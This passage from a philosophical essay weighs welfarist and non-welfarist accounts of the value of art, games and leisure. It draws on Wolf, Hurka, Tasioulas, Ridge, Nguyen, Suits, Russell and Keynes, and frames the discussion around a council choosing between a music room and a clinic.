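Bramble is right that sales are weak evidence about pleasure, and the man who lost his sense of smell shows that people can overlook something that matters a great deal to how their lives feel. But if the pleasures of *Middlemarch* are hard to notice, it is also hard to check that they are greater than those of a thriller. His evidence that they are greater is that great novels are better at immersing readers, portraying people and provoking thought, so he has to know how good the book is before he can say how much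 pleasure it gives.

Bramble's proposal about new pleasures also has odd results. A terrible film can be strange enough to give pleasures that no other film does. A pianist might play the same prelude every morning for thirty years. Unless she keeps finding something new in it, Bramble would have to say that by then the pleasure adds little or nothing to her life in itself, though it may improve the rest of her day. It seems more natural to say that playing it is one of the best parts of her day.

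Some welfarists say that *Middlemarch* is good for us because we would want to read it if we were fully informed. Bramble objects that this is backwards, because we want to read it once we see how good it is for us. But explaining its value by the pleasure it gives also seems backwards. Readers enjoy a scene because it is perceptive, and if they later decided that it was false to life, many would value that enjoyment less. So Wolf has the stronger argument, at least against a welfarist who relies on pleasure.

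### Benefit without hedonism

Other welfarists have more ways to reply. Wolf tries to answer them in advance in a footnote that distinguishes a narrow idea of welfare from a wide one. On the narrow idea, something contributes to your welfare only if it helps you live a long and healthy life, and this doesn't explain why *Middlemarch* is better than *The Da Vinci Code*. A wide idea, which includes things like enjoying what is excellent, does explain it. But she thinks any wide idea already assumes that some things are good independently of anyone's welfare, so a welfarist isn't entitled to use it.

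Theunissen, in *Against the Fundamentality of GOOD*, argues that a thing's excellence is its benefit to people, which needn't consist in pleasure. She starts from a remark by the philosopher Joseph Raz, who goes from saying that a novel is excellent to saying that it is good for you to read. As on the buck-passing account, what matters is the book's particular features, such as being formally interesting, or tender and restrained. These features could explain why reading the book benefits people, without the book also having to be good apart from any benefit.

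This gives a welfarist a way to accept most of what Wolf says about *Middlemarch*, but it leaves open her question of why it is better for us to read a tender and restrained book than a gripping and simple one. A welfarist will look for the answer in what such books do for people, and Wolf in the books themselves. Neither answer is complete, so the argument from *Middlemarch* doesn't refute welfarism in general.

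For a council, the two views have much the same practical result. Both imply that you can't judge how much a novel benefits its readers without knowing something about the novel, so a librarian who has only satisfaction scores is missing part of the evidence. Wolf also complains about students who decide in advance what they want from a course and judge it by whether they get it. People who are open to a subject may change their minds about what counts as a benefit, and a survey taken right after their first string quartet would come too early to record that change.

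Another of Wolf's arguments is weaker. Wolf argues that a swamp can be good for mosquitoes without being good overall, so if a thing is good because it benefits someone, that someone's welfare must also matter. Yet we can judge that Chopin's *Nocturnes* are good without having any opinion about whether music lovers matter. She is right about that, but hardly anyone doubts that people matter, so we could be assuming this without noticing.

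### A painting that nobody will see

Wolf doesn't think art would be worth anything in a world without people. She imagines a great painting in a vault that will destroy it if anyone tampers with the lock, and says that the painting would not be worth saving. She adds that if humanity were gone, the destruction of the Louvre would give no further cause for regret. Although she contrasts her view with Moore's, he also gave almost no value to a beautiful object that nobody perceives.

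This seems to support the welfarist, because the painting seems to become worthless exactly when it can't benefit anyone. Wolf replies that art needs people who can appreciate it, and that appreciating something is different from benefiting from it. A painting can be for an audience without being meant to benefit them, just as a child may throw a tantrum for her parents' attention without intending to make them better off.

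Bramble answers with a painting that happens to be buried where nobody will ever find it. People are capable of appreciating it, but it still doesn't seem worth preserving. So its value depends on whether anyone will actually see it. The most natural explanation for why a painting has to be seen is that seeing it is valuable. The painting then starts to look like a means to an experience that seems good for the person who has it.

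The buried painting does show that a mere capacity for appreciation isn't enough. But it doesn't follow that good art is good only because it benefits someone, because a condition of a thing's value need not be its source. In Korsgaard's example, people may love a beautiful frying pan for its own sake, but only on condition that it is useful. Bramble admits that someone could hold such a view about paintings, but finds it unappealing because it leaves the condition unexplained. He has a point, since the welfarist has a simple explanation of why paintings need viewers and Wolf doesn't offer one.

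Being worth preserving is also different from being good. If someone locked van Gogh's *Starry Night* in the vault tonight, there might be no point in paying to keep the vault dry, but the painting would be no worse. The two examples are about what to do with a painting that nobody will see, so they don't show what makes it good.

Wolf admits that she has no positive theory of what makes beauty good, if not that it benefits us. She thinks this is a good question and regrets that she can't answer it. She compares her position to arguing against egoism. A reason to help a stranger will seem mysterious to someone who assumes that all reasons are self-interested, but that doesn't show that there is no such reason. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because the opponent of egoism can cite the benefit to the stranger, while Wolf has to defend the value of a painting without citing a benefit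 to anyone.

### Effects, experiences and works

Much of this dispute is easier to follow if we separate a work of art from the experience of it and from its later effects. Picasso's *Guernica*, which condemns the bombing of a Basque town, is a painted canvas with a certain composition. Looking at it is a disturbing experience. Its later effects might include teaching a visitor some history or bringing a guest to a nearby hotel.

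Philosophers of art use *artistic value* for how good something is as art. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Art* points out that a sculpture may make a good doorstop without being a better sculpture, and that a Manet could be a better painting than a Leonardo that sold for more. The hotel's revenue is therefore not part of *Guernica*'s artistic value, nor is a choir singer's lower blood pressure part of the song's.

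Moral and intellectual merits are harder to classify. *Aestheticists* count only aesthetic value, which they usually take to lie in how a work looks or sounds and how it is put together. For them, *Guernica*'s condemnation of the bombing may be admirable, but it doesn't make the painting better as art. Pluralists count other kinds of value too. According to the course notes *Stecker, Ch 10 Artistic Value*, the pluralist Robert Stecker also counts a work's cognitive and ethical value and its contribution to the history of art.

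Forgeries are a problem for the aestheticists. When people discovered that Han van Meegeren had painted some supposed Vermeers, the pictures looked the same, but people valued them less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as evidence that originality and authenticity contribute to artistic value. Snobbery may explain some of the drop, but admiring a painting often includes admiring what the painter achieved, and copying Vermeer's style is a different achievement from inventing it.

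The philosopher Dominic Lopes challenges pluralists to explain why the moral wisdom that works of art can offer is part of their value *as art*, since other things can offer it too. A painting can also cover a crack in the wall, and nobody thinks that improves it. One answer is that you have to understand the painting to get its wisdom, whereas it covers the crack whether or not anyone looks at it. And a merit doesn't have to be unique to art to count. Patience makes someone a better teacher, even though many people who don't teach are patient.

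Until recently, most philosophers of art accepted *experientialism*, which Grant (2022), in *A sensible experientialism?*, defines as the view that a work's artistic merit, or its aesthetic value, depends on how good it is in itself to experience the work, usually with understanding and appreciation. This differs from the view that art is good for its effects, because an hour with *Guernica* could be worth having even if it led to nothing else. It also differs from hedonism, because the hour could be worth having without being pleasant.

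Michael Watkins and James Shelley object that experientialists can't explain what makes the experience of art good. If it is good because the work is good, their explanation is circular. If it is good because of how it feels, a drug that produced the same feeling as a painting would be just as good a work of art.

Grant, who says he is "allergic to experientialism", nevertheless thinks it can survive. The drug isn't what you see when you hallucinate *Starry Night*, so it gets no credit for the experience. And there is no circle if being good in itself is different from being good *as art*. Plenty of things, such as freedom, are good in themselves without being art at all. So he suggests this order of explanation:

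1. The work is beautiful, imaginative or perceptive, which makes it good in itself.
2. Because the work is good in itself, experiencing it with understanding is good in itself.
3. Because that experience is good in itself, the work has artistic merit.

The first two steps are very close to Wolf's claim that art benefits us because it is good. If they are right, even someone who defines artistic merit by the viewer's experience can agree with her about the work. A welfarist will object to the first step and say that beauty is good only because someone enjoys it or gains from it.

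Stang (2012), in *Artworks Are Not Valuable for Their Own Sake*, denies that a work's value as art makes it valuable for its own sake, although he allows that some works may be so for other reasons. His opponents include Malcolm Budd, whom Grant lists as an experientialist. Budd therefore seems to have thought both that art is valuable for its own sake and that its merit depends on the experience it gives. A reply to Stang, *Artworks are Valuable for Their Own Sake*, defends the view that works of art are ends in themselves because they have a purpose internal to them.

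None of these accounts gives the residents quite what they need. Wolf's examples are Dou, George Eliot and Chopin, but the choir that wants the music room is probably not very good. If artistic merit were all that mattered, the council could buy good loudspeakers and play recordings of a better choir for much less than £200,000. The singers would think this missed the point, because they want to do the singing themselves.

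## What makes play worth doing

The singers who refuse loudspeakers are a bit like a mountaineer who refuses a helicopter. The machine would fill the hall with music or put the climber on the summit, but they want to do it themselves. Bernard Suits, who taught philosophy at the University of Waterloo in Canada, based a theory of games on refusals like the mountaineer's. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he retells Aesop's fable about the ant who worked all summer and the grasshopper who played, and sides with the grasshopper.

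### Getting a ball into a hole the hard way

Ludwig Wittgenstein had doubted that anyone could define a game. He thought that games share only overlapping likenesses, as the members of a family do. Suits offered a definition anyway: playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas debate what this implies about the value of games. Thomas Hurka, who thinks the definition succeeds, explains its three parts using golf:

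- The *prelusory goal* is something people could bring about without playing. In golf, it is that a ball ends up in a hole in the ground.
- The *constitutive rules* forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal. Golfers may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. They have to hit it with clubs and play it from wherever it stops.
- The *lusory attitude* is the players' willing acceptance of the rules because the rules make the game possible. Golfers don't wish they could use their hands, since they would then not be playing golf.

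The attitude matters because people often do things the hard way without playing. A farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine faces the same obstacles as someone who does it for the challenge, but the farmer would get rid of them if he could.

Suppose an officer judged golf courses by the cost of each ball that ends up in a hole. The best course would be a single hole with a caretaker dropping balls into it by hand. No golf club could match that cost, however well run, because the rules of golf exist to exclude the caretaker's method. Anyone who ranks a game by how cheaply it reaches its prelusory goal (the result described apart from the rules, such as a ball in a hole) has misunderstood the game, and will nearly always find a cheaper way to reach that goal that isn't the game.

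Golfers still care about efficiency once they have accepted the rules, however. They try to reach the hole in the fewest strokes, just as climbers look for the best route that still involves climbing. The definition shows only that getting balls into holes isn't the purpose of golf. An officer could still choose a more sensible output, such as hours of golf that people enjoy, and compare courses by that.

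Ridge (2021) reports in *Games and the Good Life* that John Tasioulas finds Suits's definition of a game too broad. Courts try to prevent crime, and their rules forbid some efficient ways of preventing it, such as punishing the innocent. If officials accept those rules so that they can administer justified punishment, the definition seems to imply that they are playing a game. Suits could answer that a decent judge accepts the rules because it is wrong to punish innocent people, and not just to make the activity possible. In any case, Hurka thinks a few mismatches with ordinary English wouldn't matter if the definition picks out something unified and interesting.

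A bigger gap is that the definition gives no reason to play. Someone who dislikes golf may agree that it involves "unnecessary obstacles" and think that is what is wrong with it.

### Hurka's case for difficulty

Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, accepts that games are fun but thinks this can't be the whole reason we love them. Fun doesn't explain why people admire great players or spend years developing their own skill. He argues that good games are difficult, and that succeeding at something difficult is good in itself. The goal of a game is trivial, so any value besides fun must lie in how the players reach it.

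Hurka gives two arguments that difficulty has this kind of value. One starts from what we call an achievement. Tying your shoelaces isn't an achievement unless a disability makes it hard. Building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. Difficulty seems to account for much of the difference in both cases.

His other argument uses the *experience machine*, which Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine stimulates your brain to give you the pleasure of any activity you like. You might believe you were climbing Everest or discovering a cure for cancer while you were doing neither. Nozick meant it as a counterexample to hedonism, since life on the machine seems to lack something however pleasant it is. Hurka answers that people on the machine have lost touch with reality, because they don't know what is going on around them and never carry out any of their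 aims. He concludes that knowledge and achievement are good in themselves. In knowledge the mind fits the world, and in achievement a person makes the world fit the mind, without relying on luck.

A hedonist will say that nothing of value is missing, just as they would about the pill that replaced the exhibition. But if someone is reluctant to plug in, the example gives them a reason to think that a real game of golf is better than a perfect illusion of one.

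Hurka then offers a simple scoring model to show why some achievements are better than others. Each goal that a person reaches gets one unit, plus one more for every other goal that she reached as a means to it. Imagine a golfer who plays a hole in four strokes, which is par. She does this by reaching the green in two strokes and then taking two putts. She reaches the green by driving onto the fairway and hitting an accurate approach. She manages the putts by rolling the first one close and tapping in the second. That makes seven goals:

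| Goals | Units for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the top (making par) | 1 + 6 = 7 | 7 |
| 2 in the middle (reaching the green, two putts) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 |
| 4 at the bottom (the four strokes) | 1 | 4 |
| All seven | | 17 |

The sum is 7 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 17. If she had reached seven unconnected goals, such as seven good shots on a practice ground, the sum would have been only 7. Hurka suggests adding value for variety and precision, and for goals that take in a lot at once, as when a chess player grasps the whole board. These features also make an activity hard, so the model explains why difficulty and value go together.

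In this model, if the golfer misses her last short putt, she loses the unit for that stroke, the three for two-putting and the seven for par, and her score drops from 17 to 6. It is hard to believe that a tiny error at the end could destroy nearly two thirds of the value of playing the hole. Hurka says the model is artificial, so the exact numbers don't matter much. But he does think that if two baseball teams play equally well and one wins, the winners' play is intrinsically better. This is plausible if the question is what the players achieved, but less so if it is whether they had a good afternoon.

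The model also leaves out physical strength. Hurka admits he isn't sure why we value the brute force in weightlifting but not in a pie-eating contest.

He finds another value in games besides their difficulty. Many philosophers have held that loving a good thing for what makes it good is itself good. If so, people who play partly because the game is hard are doing something good and loving it for the right reason. A professional who cares only about the money misses this value, but few players are like that. The baseball player Pete Rose was notorious for how much he would do to win. Yet during a 1975 World Series game, he told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost, and afterwards he said much the same to his manager.

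Aristotle held that when an activity aims at a separate product, the product is better than the activity. Golf aims at getting a ball into a hole, but nobody thinks that result is better than the game. If Hurka is right, an activity can need a goal without getting its value from that goal, so judging golf only by what it produces overlooks what makes it worth playing.

But Hurka also thinks that when two activities are equally difficult, one that brings about something good is better in itself than one that doesn't. He says we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. By the same reasoning, a doctor who saves a patient by making a difficult diagnosis has achieved more than a chess player who finds an equally difficult move. So the officers could accept everything Hurka says about play and still prefer the clinic, even before they count the benefit to the patients.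 The residents might reply that the clinic would give these achievements to a few doctors, while the music room would be open to everyone.

### Joe, who counts blades of grass

Tasioulas thinks Hurka has this backwards. He describes Joe, whose main pursuit in life is counting the blades of grass in as many lawns as he can in a year. At the end of the year, Joe has to remember the number of blades in each lawn and describe its general condition. His rules require him to count by hand, without help, for twelve hours a day, and to fast every other day. He finds this fulfilling but gets little pleasure from it, and he becomes good enough to count ten times as many lawns as an amateur.

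Joe has done something difficult, and he accepts his rules for the sake of the activity, but Tasioulas thinks there is next to nothing valuable in what Joe does. He holds that difficulty adds value only to an activity that is already worthwhile in some other way. In games, this other value, the *framing value*, is typically play itself. Hurka and Tasioulas write in their joint abstract that Tasioulas takes play, not achievement, to be the primary intrinsic good internal to games.

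To support this, he changes the story. Suppose Joe enjoys the counting, doesn't take it very seriously, spends no more than seven days a year on it, and doesn't harm his health. Suppose other people join in and hold an annual festival. Praising the champion grass-counter now seems much less odd, although the counting is no harder than before.

Hurka can partly answer the original case, because he allows that an achievement may have little value if all the smaller goals within it are of the same repetitive type, as they are in counting grass. But Joe could also count dandelions on Tuesdays, sketch each lawn from memory and recite his totals backwards. This would be harder and more varied, but probably not much more worthwhile. The example therefore seems to show that difficulty has little value by itself, though it doesn't show that it has none.

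Tasioulas also points out that many games have little to do with achievement. Children play blind man's buff, factory workers kick a ball around at lunchtime, and a pensioner enjoys her weekly bingo. He thinks people who play games of chance enjoy surrendering to fate. He accuses Hurka of defending games "in the spirit of the work ethics" by praising play for the qualities people admire in a good employee.

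The accusation is only partly fair, because Hurka says openly that he is defending only good games, which he takes to be reasonably difficult ones, and bingo is not one of them. But a council that adopted his account as a general theory of play would build a chess academy and close the bingo hall, which would be a strange way to provide for play. Tasioulas can explain why the pensioner's evening of bingo is worthwhile even though she won't get any better at it.

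He has more trouble saying what is good about play. He relies on the idea that play is part of human welfare and cites the right to play in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. This is close to Finnis's claim that play is a self-evident good and is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts it.

### Ridge's compromise

Michael Ridge argues that neither play nor achievement always comes first. He begins by distinguishing playing a game from simply playing. A child who rolls down a hill is playing, but not playing a game. A jaded footballer who shows up only for his salary is playing a game, but he isn't playing in the sense that the child is.

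Ridge defines play, in the sense that applies to children, as unscripted activity for the fun of it. Many writers have defined it as doing something for its own sake. Ridge objects that people can engage in religious contemplation for its own sake, and they would be offended to be told they were playing. Very young children also play, but they may not have the concepts needed to do something "for its own sake". So a defender of play has to say more than that people do it without a further purpose.

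Ridge agrees with Tasioulas that an achievement needs a framing value, but he denies that it has to be play. It could be beauty, humour, or even something useful such as fitness. The jaded footballer can still produce a beautiful pass, and that may be enough to make his achievement good for its own sake. The value of an achievement can also help explain the value of play. If someone wins a hard game of chess with an elegant combination, the elegance helps make the win a valuable achievement, and her enjoyment is better because she is enjoying something good. Ridge calls this the *variable-priority* view.

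If usefulness can be a framing value, then evidence that singing is good for the lungs could help show that singing well is good for its own sake, a bit like Kagan's suggestion about Lincoln's pen. The residents could then argue both that singing is useful and that it is good for its own sake.

The philosopher Gwen Bradford, like Hurka, thinks that achievements are good even without a framing value. On her account, every achievement exercises two important human capacities, reason and the will, and exercising them excellently is good in itself. Ridge replies that using your will on something hard isn't necessarily using it excellently if the thing isn't worth doing. He considers a man who spent 66 years growing the world's longest fingernails, which reached a combined length of more than nine metres and left him in constant pain and unable to open his hand. Ridge grants that this took perseverance,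 which is a virtue, but he thinks the value lies in that virtue, not in the nails or in growing them.

Some people admire the man, so the example may not persuade everyone, but Ridge's view doesn't depend on it. Even if every achievement has a little value, Hurka and Bradford agree that achievements can be much better when they involve something else worth pursuing, and sometimes that will be play.

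Ridge also makes a simpler point, which may be the most useful one in the debate. When asked why they play chess, people mention a beautiful attack, the friends they play with, or the engaging challenge. They don't say they want achievements, which would sound vain and leave out what they love about chess. A challenge can be engaging even if you lose, which explains better than Hurka's model why the golfer who missed her putt might still be glad she came.

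### Freedom

Difficulty doesn't explain why people also love easy games. In *Freedom and the Value of Games*, Gingerich (2018) argues that much of what is good about games is the experience of freedom they offer. They offer it partly because nobody has to play them, and many games also leave players a lot of room to choose what happens during play.

Gingerich's main example is *The Quiet Year*, in which players draw a map of a community that has survived an apocalypse and tell stories about its struggles. The game ends after a year, when the "Frost Shepherds" come, and the rules don't specify who they are. The players decide how the story goes, how the community deals with its problems, and what they are trying to do. Most people would probably find this easier than chess, but Gingerich finds that in chess the position on the board dictates most of the moves he should make. An expert at draughts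 may feel that every move is forced. Gingerich concludes that an easier game can be more valuable than a harder one in this respect.

He accepts that freedom needs some structure. If you have a board and stones but no rules, you will probably push the stones around for a minute and get bored, whereas the rules of go give you interesting choices. Those choices also have few consequences outside the game. Someone trying to save Venice's canals has to worry about what her plan will do to house prices, and may never find out whether it worked. A go player can make a bold decision, see how it turns out within the hour, and then put the stones away.

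This fits lunchtime football and children's make-believe much better than Hurka's account does. It fits bingo less well, since the players choose nothing after buying their cards. They are free to stay at home, but that is true of almost anything people do in their spare time, including things that aren't worth doing. Gingerich doesn't claim that freedom is the only value of games, and it would be surprising if one value explained why both bingo and *The Quiet Year* are worth playing.

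### Trying to win without caring about winning

People normally choose a means because they want an end. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, argues that many players choose an end because they want to go through the means. He calls this *striving play*. A striving player tries to win, perhaps desperately, but she took up that goal only for the struggle, and she loses interest in it when the game is over. Nguyen contrasts this with *achievement play*, in which people play because winning itself matters to them.

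In a talk abstract (University of Kent, *Keynote 4, Michael Ridge*), Ridge and Nguyen give the example of "stupid games", in which failing is the fun part. The party game Twister seems to be one. Falling over is the best part, but only if you were really trying to stay up. So people can earnestly pursue a goal they don't think is worth reaching and may even hope to miss.

This makes it risky to judge a game by the goals its players pursue. People playing Twister try as hard as they can not to fall, but a visitor who concluded that they wanted help with their balance would be mistaken.

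Nguyen thinks that much of the value of striving play is aesthetic. Players can enjoy the elegance of a good move, the process of working it out, and the harmony they feel when a challenge takes everything they have. Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, accepts that these experiences are worth having but doubts that they are the main value of games. He makes several objections:

- Some of what we admire in sport isn't beautiful. There is nothing especially elegant about the extra strength that wins a weightlifting contest, or about a runner forcing herself on through exhaustion.
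- Players are often too busy to notice. A basketball player taking the last shot of a series has to think about the rim and the defender's hand, and might miss if he stopped to appreciate how stretched he was.
- Many players want to perform under pressure, and most people feel pressure only when they care about the result outside the game. The golfer Lee Trevino said that pressure is playing for five dollars with two in your pocket.
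- A novice on an easy climb may feel just as stretched as an expert on a much harder one. If that feeling were what mattered, the novice's climb would be as valuable as the expert's, and he would have no reason to improve.

The point about attention is weaker than it looks. A person absorbed in a novel isn't thinking about her absorption, but it is still part of what makes reading good. Players may similarly value having their abilities fully stretched, even if they don't notice it at the time.

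The implication about novices that Hurka objects to would be welcome to a weak choir, because it means beginners can get one of the best things about singing from their first difficult piece, before they sing well. He is right that this doesn't explain why they should practise, but they might practise because they want to sing better music or because the easy pieces no longer challenge them. We may need both accounts, Hurka's to explain why the expert's climb is more impressive and Nguyen's to explain why the novice came home just as happy.

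Finally, Hurka returns to the experience machine, which could give you all the experiences Nguyen describes while you sat motionless. Yet that seems far less valuable than climbing a real rock face. This counts against the view that only the feeling matters. But Nguyen is interested in players' experience of their *own* agency, and people on the machine aren't doing any of the things they seem to be doing. Gingerich makes this explicit in his account of freedom, which counts only the experiences of players who really are free in some respect. If an experience has to be accurate to have its full value, the machine can't supply that value.

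### A world with nothing left to do

Suits didn't think that play was just one good thing among others. The last part of *The Grasshopper* describes a utopia in which people can have anything they want at once, including houses, willing partners, perfect mental health and complete scientific knowledge. He asks what they would do all day. His argument is roughly this:

1. In utopia nobody needs to do anything in order to get something else.
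2. So activities that people value only as means, such as ordinary work, would disappear.
3. The only activity left that involves striving would be playing games, because people who play games choose obstacles they don't need.
4. So playing games is what makes utopia worth living in, and is the "ideal of existence".

Utopians who missed carpentry could still build houses by hand, and those who missed science could investigate questions whose answers they could have looked up. But they would do it for the challenge, so carpentry and science would become games.

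The argument depends on there being nothing else worth doing. Suits thought that art would disappear because he took its subject to be people's "hopes and fears, triumphs and tragedies" (quoted in Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia*), and he couldn't see how these would exist in utopia. But utopians who cared about their games would have plenty of triumphs and tragedies, such as winning or losing a penalty shoot-out. They could also go on reading *Middlemarch*, as people now read about wars they never fought in.

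Friendship, conversation and listening to music don't seem to be games either, since nobody has to add an obstacle to make them worthwhile. Singing also fits Suits's definition badly. A mountaineer needs a rule against using a machine to reach the summit, but a choir needs no rule against using one to fill the hall with sound, because its members want to sing.

Suits could say that listening and talking involve no striving, and that people need something to strive for. That may be true, but then he should conclude only that games are the best form of striving in utopia, which leaves open whether striving is better than love or understanding. The activities people would turn to when they had everything else aren't necessarily the most valuable ones, just as a family may play cards every day of a rainy holiday without thinking that cards are better than the beach.

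Hurka rejects the strong conclusion for similar reasons. He thinks many other things are as good as playing games, and elsewhere he mentions pleasure, understanding and love. He adds that utopia would lack something valuable that we have now, which is the extra value work has when it produces a good result that wouldn't otherwise exist. People there could play at farming or medicine, following all the same difficult procedures, but anyone they fed or cured could have been fed or cured by pushing a button. He compares this with Moore's observation that the best possible world would contain no compassion for real pain, since it would contain no real pain. A world can be better overall and still lack some good things, so we can't find out what is best in life just by asking what would be left in a perfect world.

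Suits himself imagined his utopia failing. In a passage Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, the inhabitants come to feel that if their lives are merely games, they are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and eventually ban the computers. Carpentry becomes necessary again, and games go back to being a way of passing the time. Mitchell reads this as an invitation to think about why we value work and play as we do. The passage also suggests that many people want their efforts to be needed, which is close to what Hurka says utopia can't offer.

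Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, argues that the utopian claim fails on its own terms because life without any needs would be so different from ours that we can't imagine the games people would play, and therefore have no good reason to believe those games would be the ideal of existence. This may be too pessimistic about chess, which already meets no material need. But it is hard to know whether chess would still interest people after a thousand years with nothing else they needed to do.

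Ridge draws a more modest conclusion from the thought experiment, that games are an unusually *resilient* source of value, because he thinks people can enjoy overcoming obstacles even when the world no longer supplies any. Much of what we do lacks this resilience. Suits remarked that the ideal of preventive medicine is "its own extinction". If the clinic succeeded in preventing all illness in the town, it could close, and its staff could join the choir or take up golf. But people do still fall ill, and the resilience of games doesn't justify making them wait for treatment.

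## What leisure is for

Philosophers have often reserved the word *leisure* for free time that people spend on something worth doing for its own sake. After her shift, a nurse might lie on the sofa because her feet hurt, which is rest. She might sit in the garden doing nothing in particular, which is idleness, or watch a quiz show, which is amusement. Or she might go to choir practice, which is leisure in this sense, even though it is more tiring than lying on the sofa and may be less amusing than the quiz show.

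On that definition, leisure trivially involves something with intrinsic value. It is less obvious which activities qualify, and whether free time exists for the sake of work or the reverse.

### Aristotle on work, rest and music

Aristotle thinks that rest serves work and work serves leisure. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that we toil to have leisure, just as we make war to have peace. He treats amusement as a form of rest, which people need because they can't work without stopping, but he thinks it childish to suppose that we work hard all our lives to amuse ourselves. In the *Politics* he recommends taking amusements at suitable times, like medicines.

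Aristotle then asks why Greek parents had their sons taught music. Reading and writing help people make money and run a household, and gymnastics gives them health and strength, but he says music does none of this. He concludes that earlier generations must have included it in education for enjoyment in leisure. He would probably have been surprised by the officers' estimate that a music room gives residents two extra years of healthy life, and he would have thought it irrelevant.

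Most residents would find Aristotle awkward to rely on, though, because the activity he ranks highest is contemplation, the exercise of reason in thinking about the truth. One of his arguments is that contemplation produces nothing beyond itself, whereas soldiers and politicians are always trying to bring about something else. That seems an odd objection to them, because if a brave act is good in itself and also saves a city, saving the city ought to make it better.

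According to *The Midlife Crisis* (Setiya, 2014), when Aristotle says we choose one thing "for the sake of" another, he may mean that the second explains the value of the first, even if the first is more than a means. Courage in battle is admirable apart from its results, but its value depends on there being a life worth defending, and nobody would start a war just to be brave. If everything we did were like this, we would spend our lives fixing problems and have nothing to do once they were fixed.

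Setiya finds the same thought in John Stuart Mill, who had been raised to reform the world. Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if he achieved everything he was working for, realised he would not, and had a breakdown. Wordsworth's poems helped him recover, because the pleasure he took in them had "no connexion with struggle or imperfection" and would remain after the reformers had finished. Suits raises a similar question with his utopia, but his answer is games rather than poetry.

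This is a good reason to want some activities that don't consist in fixing problems, though it isn't a reason to rank them above the clinic. Setiya himself points out that a good can depend on another without being inferior to it. Composing music is worthwhile only because music is worth hearing or performing, but it doesn't follow that composers should stop composing and listen instead.

### Pieper, Russell and Keynes

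The German philosopher Josef Pieper revived the classical idea of leisure in *Leisure the Basis of Culture* (1948). For him, leisure is a receptive state of mind. In a passage that Commonweal quotes, he calls it "a form of stillness" and says that only a person who is still can hear. In this sense, a tourist who spends a free fortnight in Rome ticking churches off a list has very little leisure.

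Whitmer notes in *Cult* that leisure of this kind is closer to school than to a break from work, and can be hard work itself. Such effort can be compatible with stillness, since someone following a difficult string quartet has to concentrate but isn't trying to change anything. Pieper's account fits listening and looking better than it fits playing. A tennis player in the middle of a rally is neither still nor receptive in any ordinary sense, yet it would seem strange to say she is not at leisure.

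Bertrand Russell had a less solemn idea of leisure. *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) proposed a four-hour working day, with the rest of the day for people to use as they liked. Russell imagined an invention that lets pin makers produce twice as many pins in the same time. The world already has enough pins, so the sensible response would be for everyone to work half as long. In practice, half of them lose their jobs and the others go on working eight hours. The total free time is the same either way, but in the second case it makes people miserable.

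Russell blamed a "cult of efficiency" for making people think everything should be done for the sake of something else. He complained that people praise the baker for making bread but consider you frivolous for enjoying it, unless you eat only to get strength for your work. He argued that goods are worth producing only because someone will enjoy consuming them.

But much of Russell's own case is about results. He predicted that shorter hours would give doctors time to keep up with medicine, make ordinary people kinder, and end the taste for war. The last prediction is hard to believe, since leisured aristocrats have started many wars. And if kindness were the main reason for a four-hour day, a survey showing that people with more free time were no kinder would refute the argument.

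In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) forecast that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. People might then work three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, largely because they would still want something to do. He expected this growth to lead them to "once more value ends above means and prefer the good to the useful".

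Keynes made fun of the "purposive" man, who cares only about the future results of what he does. This man does not love his cat. He loves her future kittens, or rather their kittens, and so on "to the end of cat-dom". The example is a comic version of Aristotle's endless series of purposes. But Keynes also thought it would stay reasonable to be purposive for *other* people after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself, and a supporter of the clinic could fairly quote that to the choir.

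The century covered by Keynes's forecast is nearly over, and Britain and the United States are several times richer per person than they were in 1930. But a full-time job in either country still usually takes 35 to 40 hours a week, more than twice what Keynes expected. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* reported that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off had taken most of the productivity gains since then.

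Another possible explanation comes from Keynes's essay, which distinguishes needs we feel whatever other people have from needs we satisfy only by being better off than our neighbours. Keynes thought the second kind might be insatiable, since everyone's standards rise together. Organisations can also fill whatever time they save. In *AI-era philosophy must rediscover the lost art of taking our time*, the philosopher David Oderberg (2026) complains that email made academic work faster for a while and then led to more email. Many office workers would recognise the pattern.

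Long hours are poor evidence that people think work matters more than leisure. Some people prefer the money, but others would like to work twenty hours a week for half the pay and can't find an employer in their trade who offers it. Russell suggested that, once everyone had the necessities and some comforts, people should vote at each stage on whether to have more leisure or more goods, but few people have ever had such a vote.

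### Walking home and going for a walk

Setiya's distinction between *telic* and *atelic* activities helps explain why it is odd to hurry leisure. A telic activity, from the Greek *telos*, or end, aims at a point where it is complete. Walking home is telic because it is complete once you are home. An atelic activity has no such point. You can stop going for a walk, but you can't finish it in the way you finish walking home. Spending time with friends is also atelic.

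Suppose the nurse lives two miles from the clinic. Walking home takes her forty minutes at three miles an hour and thirty at four. If she only wants to be at home, the faster walk is better, and the bus is probably better still. Output per hour is a sensible measure in that case because the trip has an output, her arrival, and she would like to spend less time getting there.

Someone out for a walk does exactly one hour of walking per hour, however fast she goes, so nobody can improve her hourly output. If she counted miles instead, she would be giving herself a distance to cover, which is a telic aim. Setiya says that with telic ends we should ask how many, not how much. We can ask how many essays someone has published, but it makes little sense to ask how many understandings of Aristotle she has completed.

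Atelic activities can still be expensive or cheap. The music room costs £25 for each hour of music-making, and if another building would provide the same hours for £15, the choir should want to know. The distinction only rules out treating the time people spend on the activity as something to reduce. Performing a requiem in half the usual time, for example, would not double the choir's productivity.

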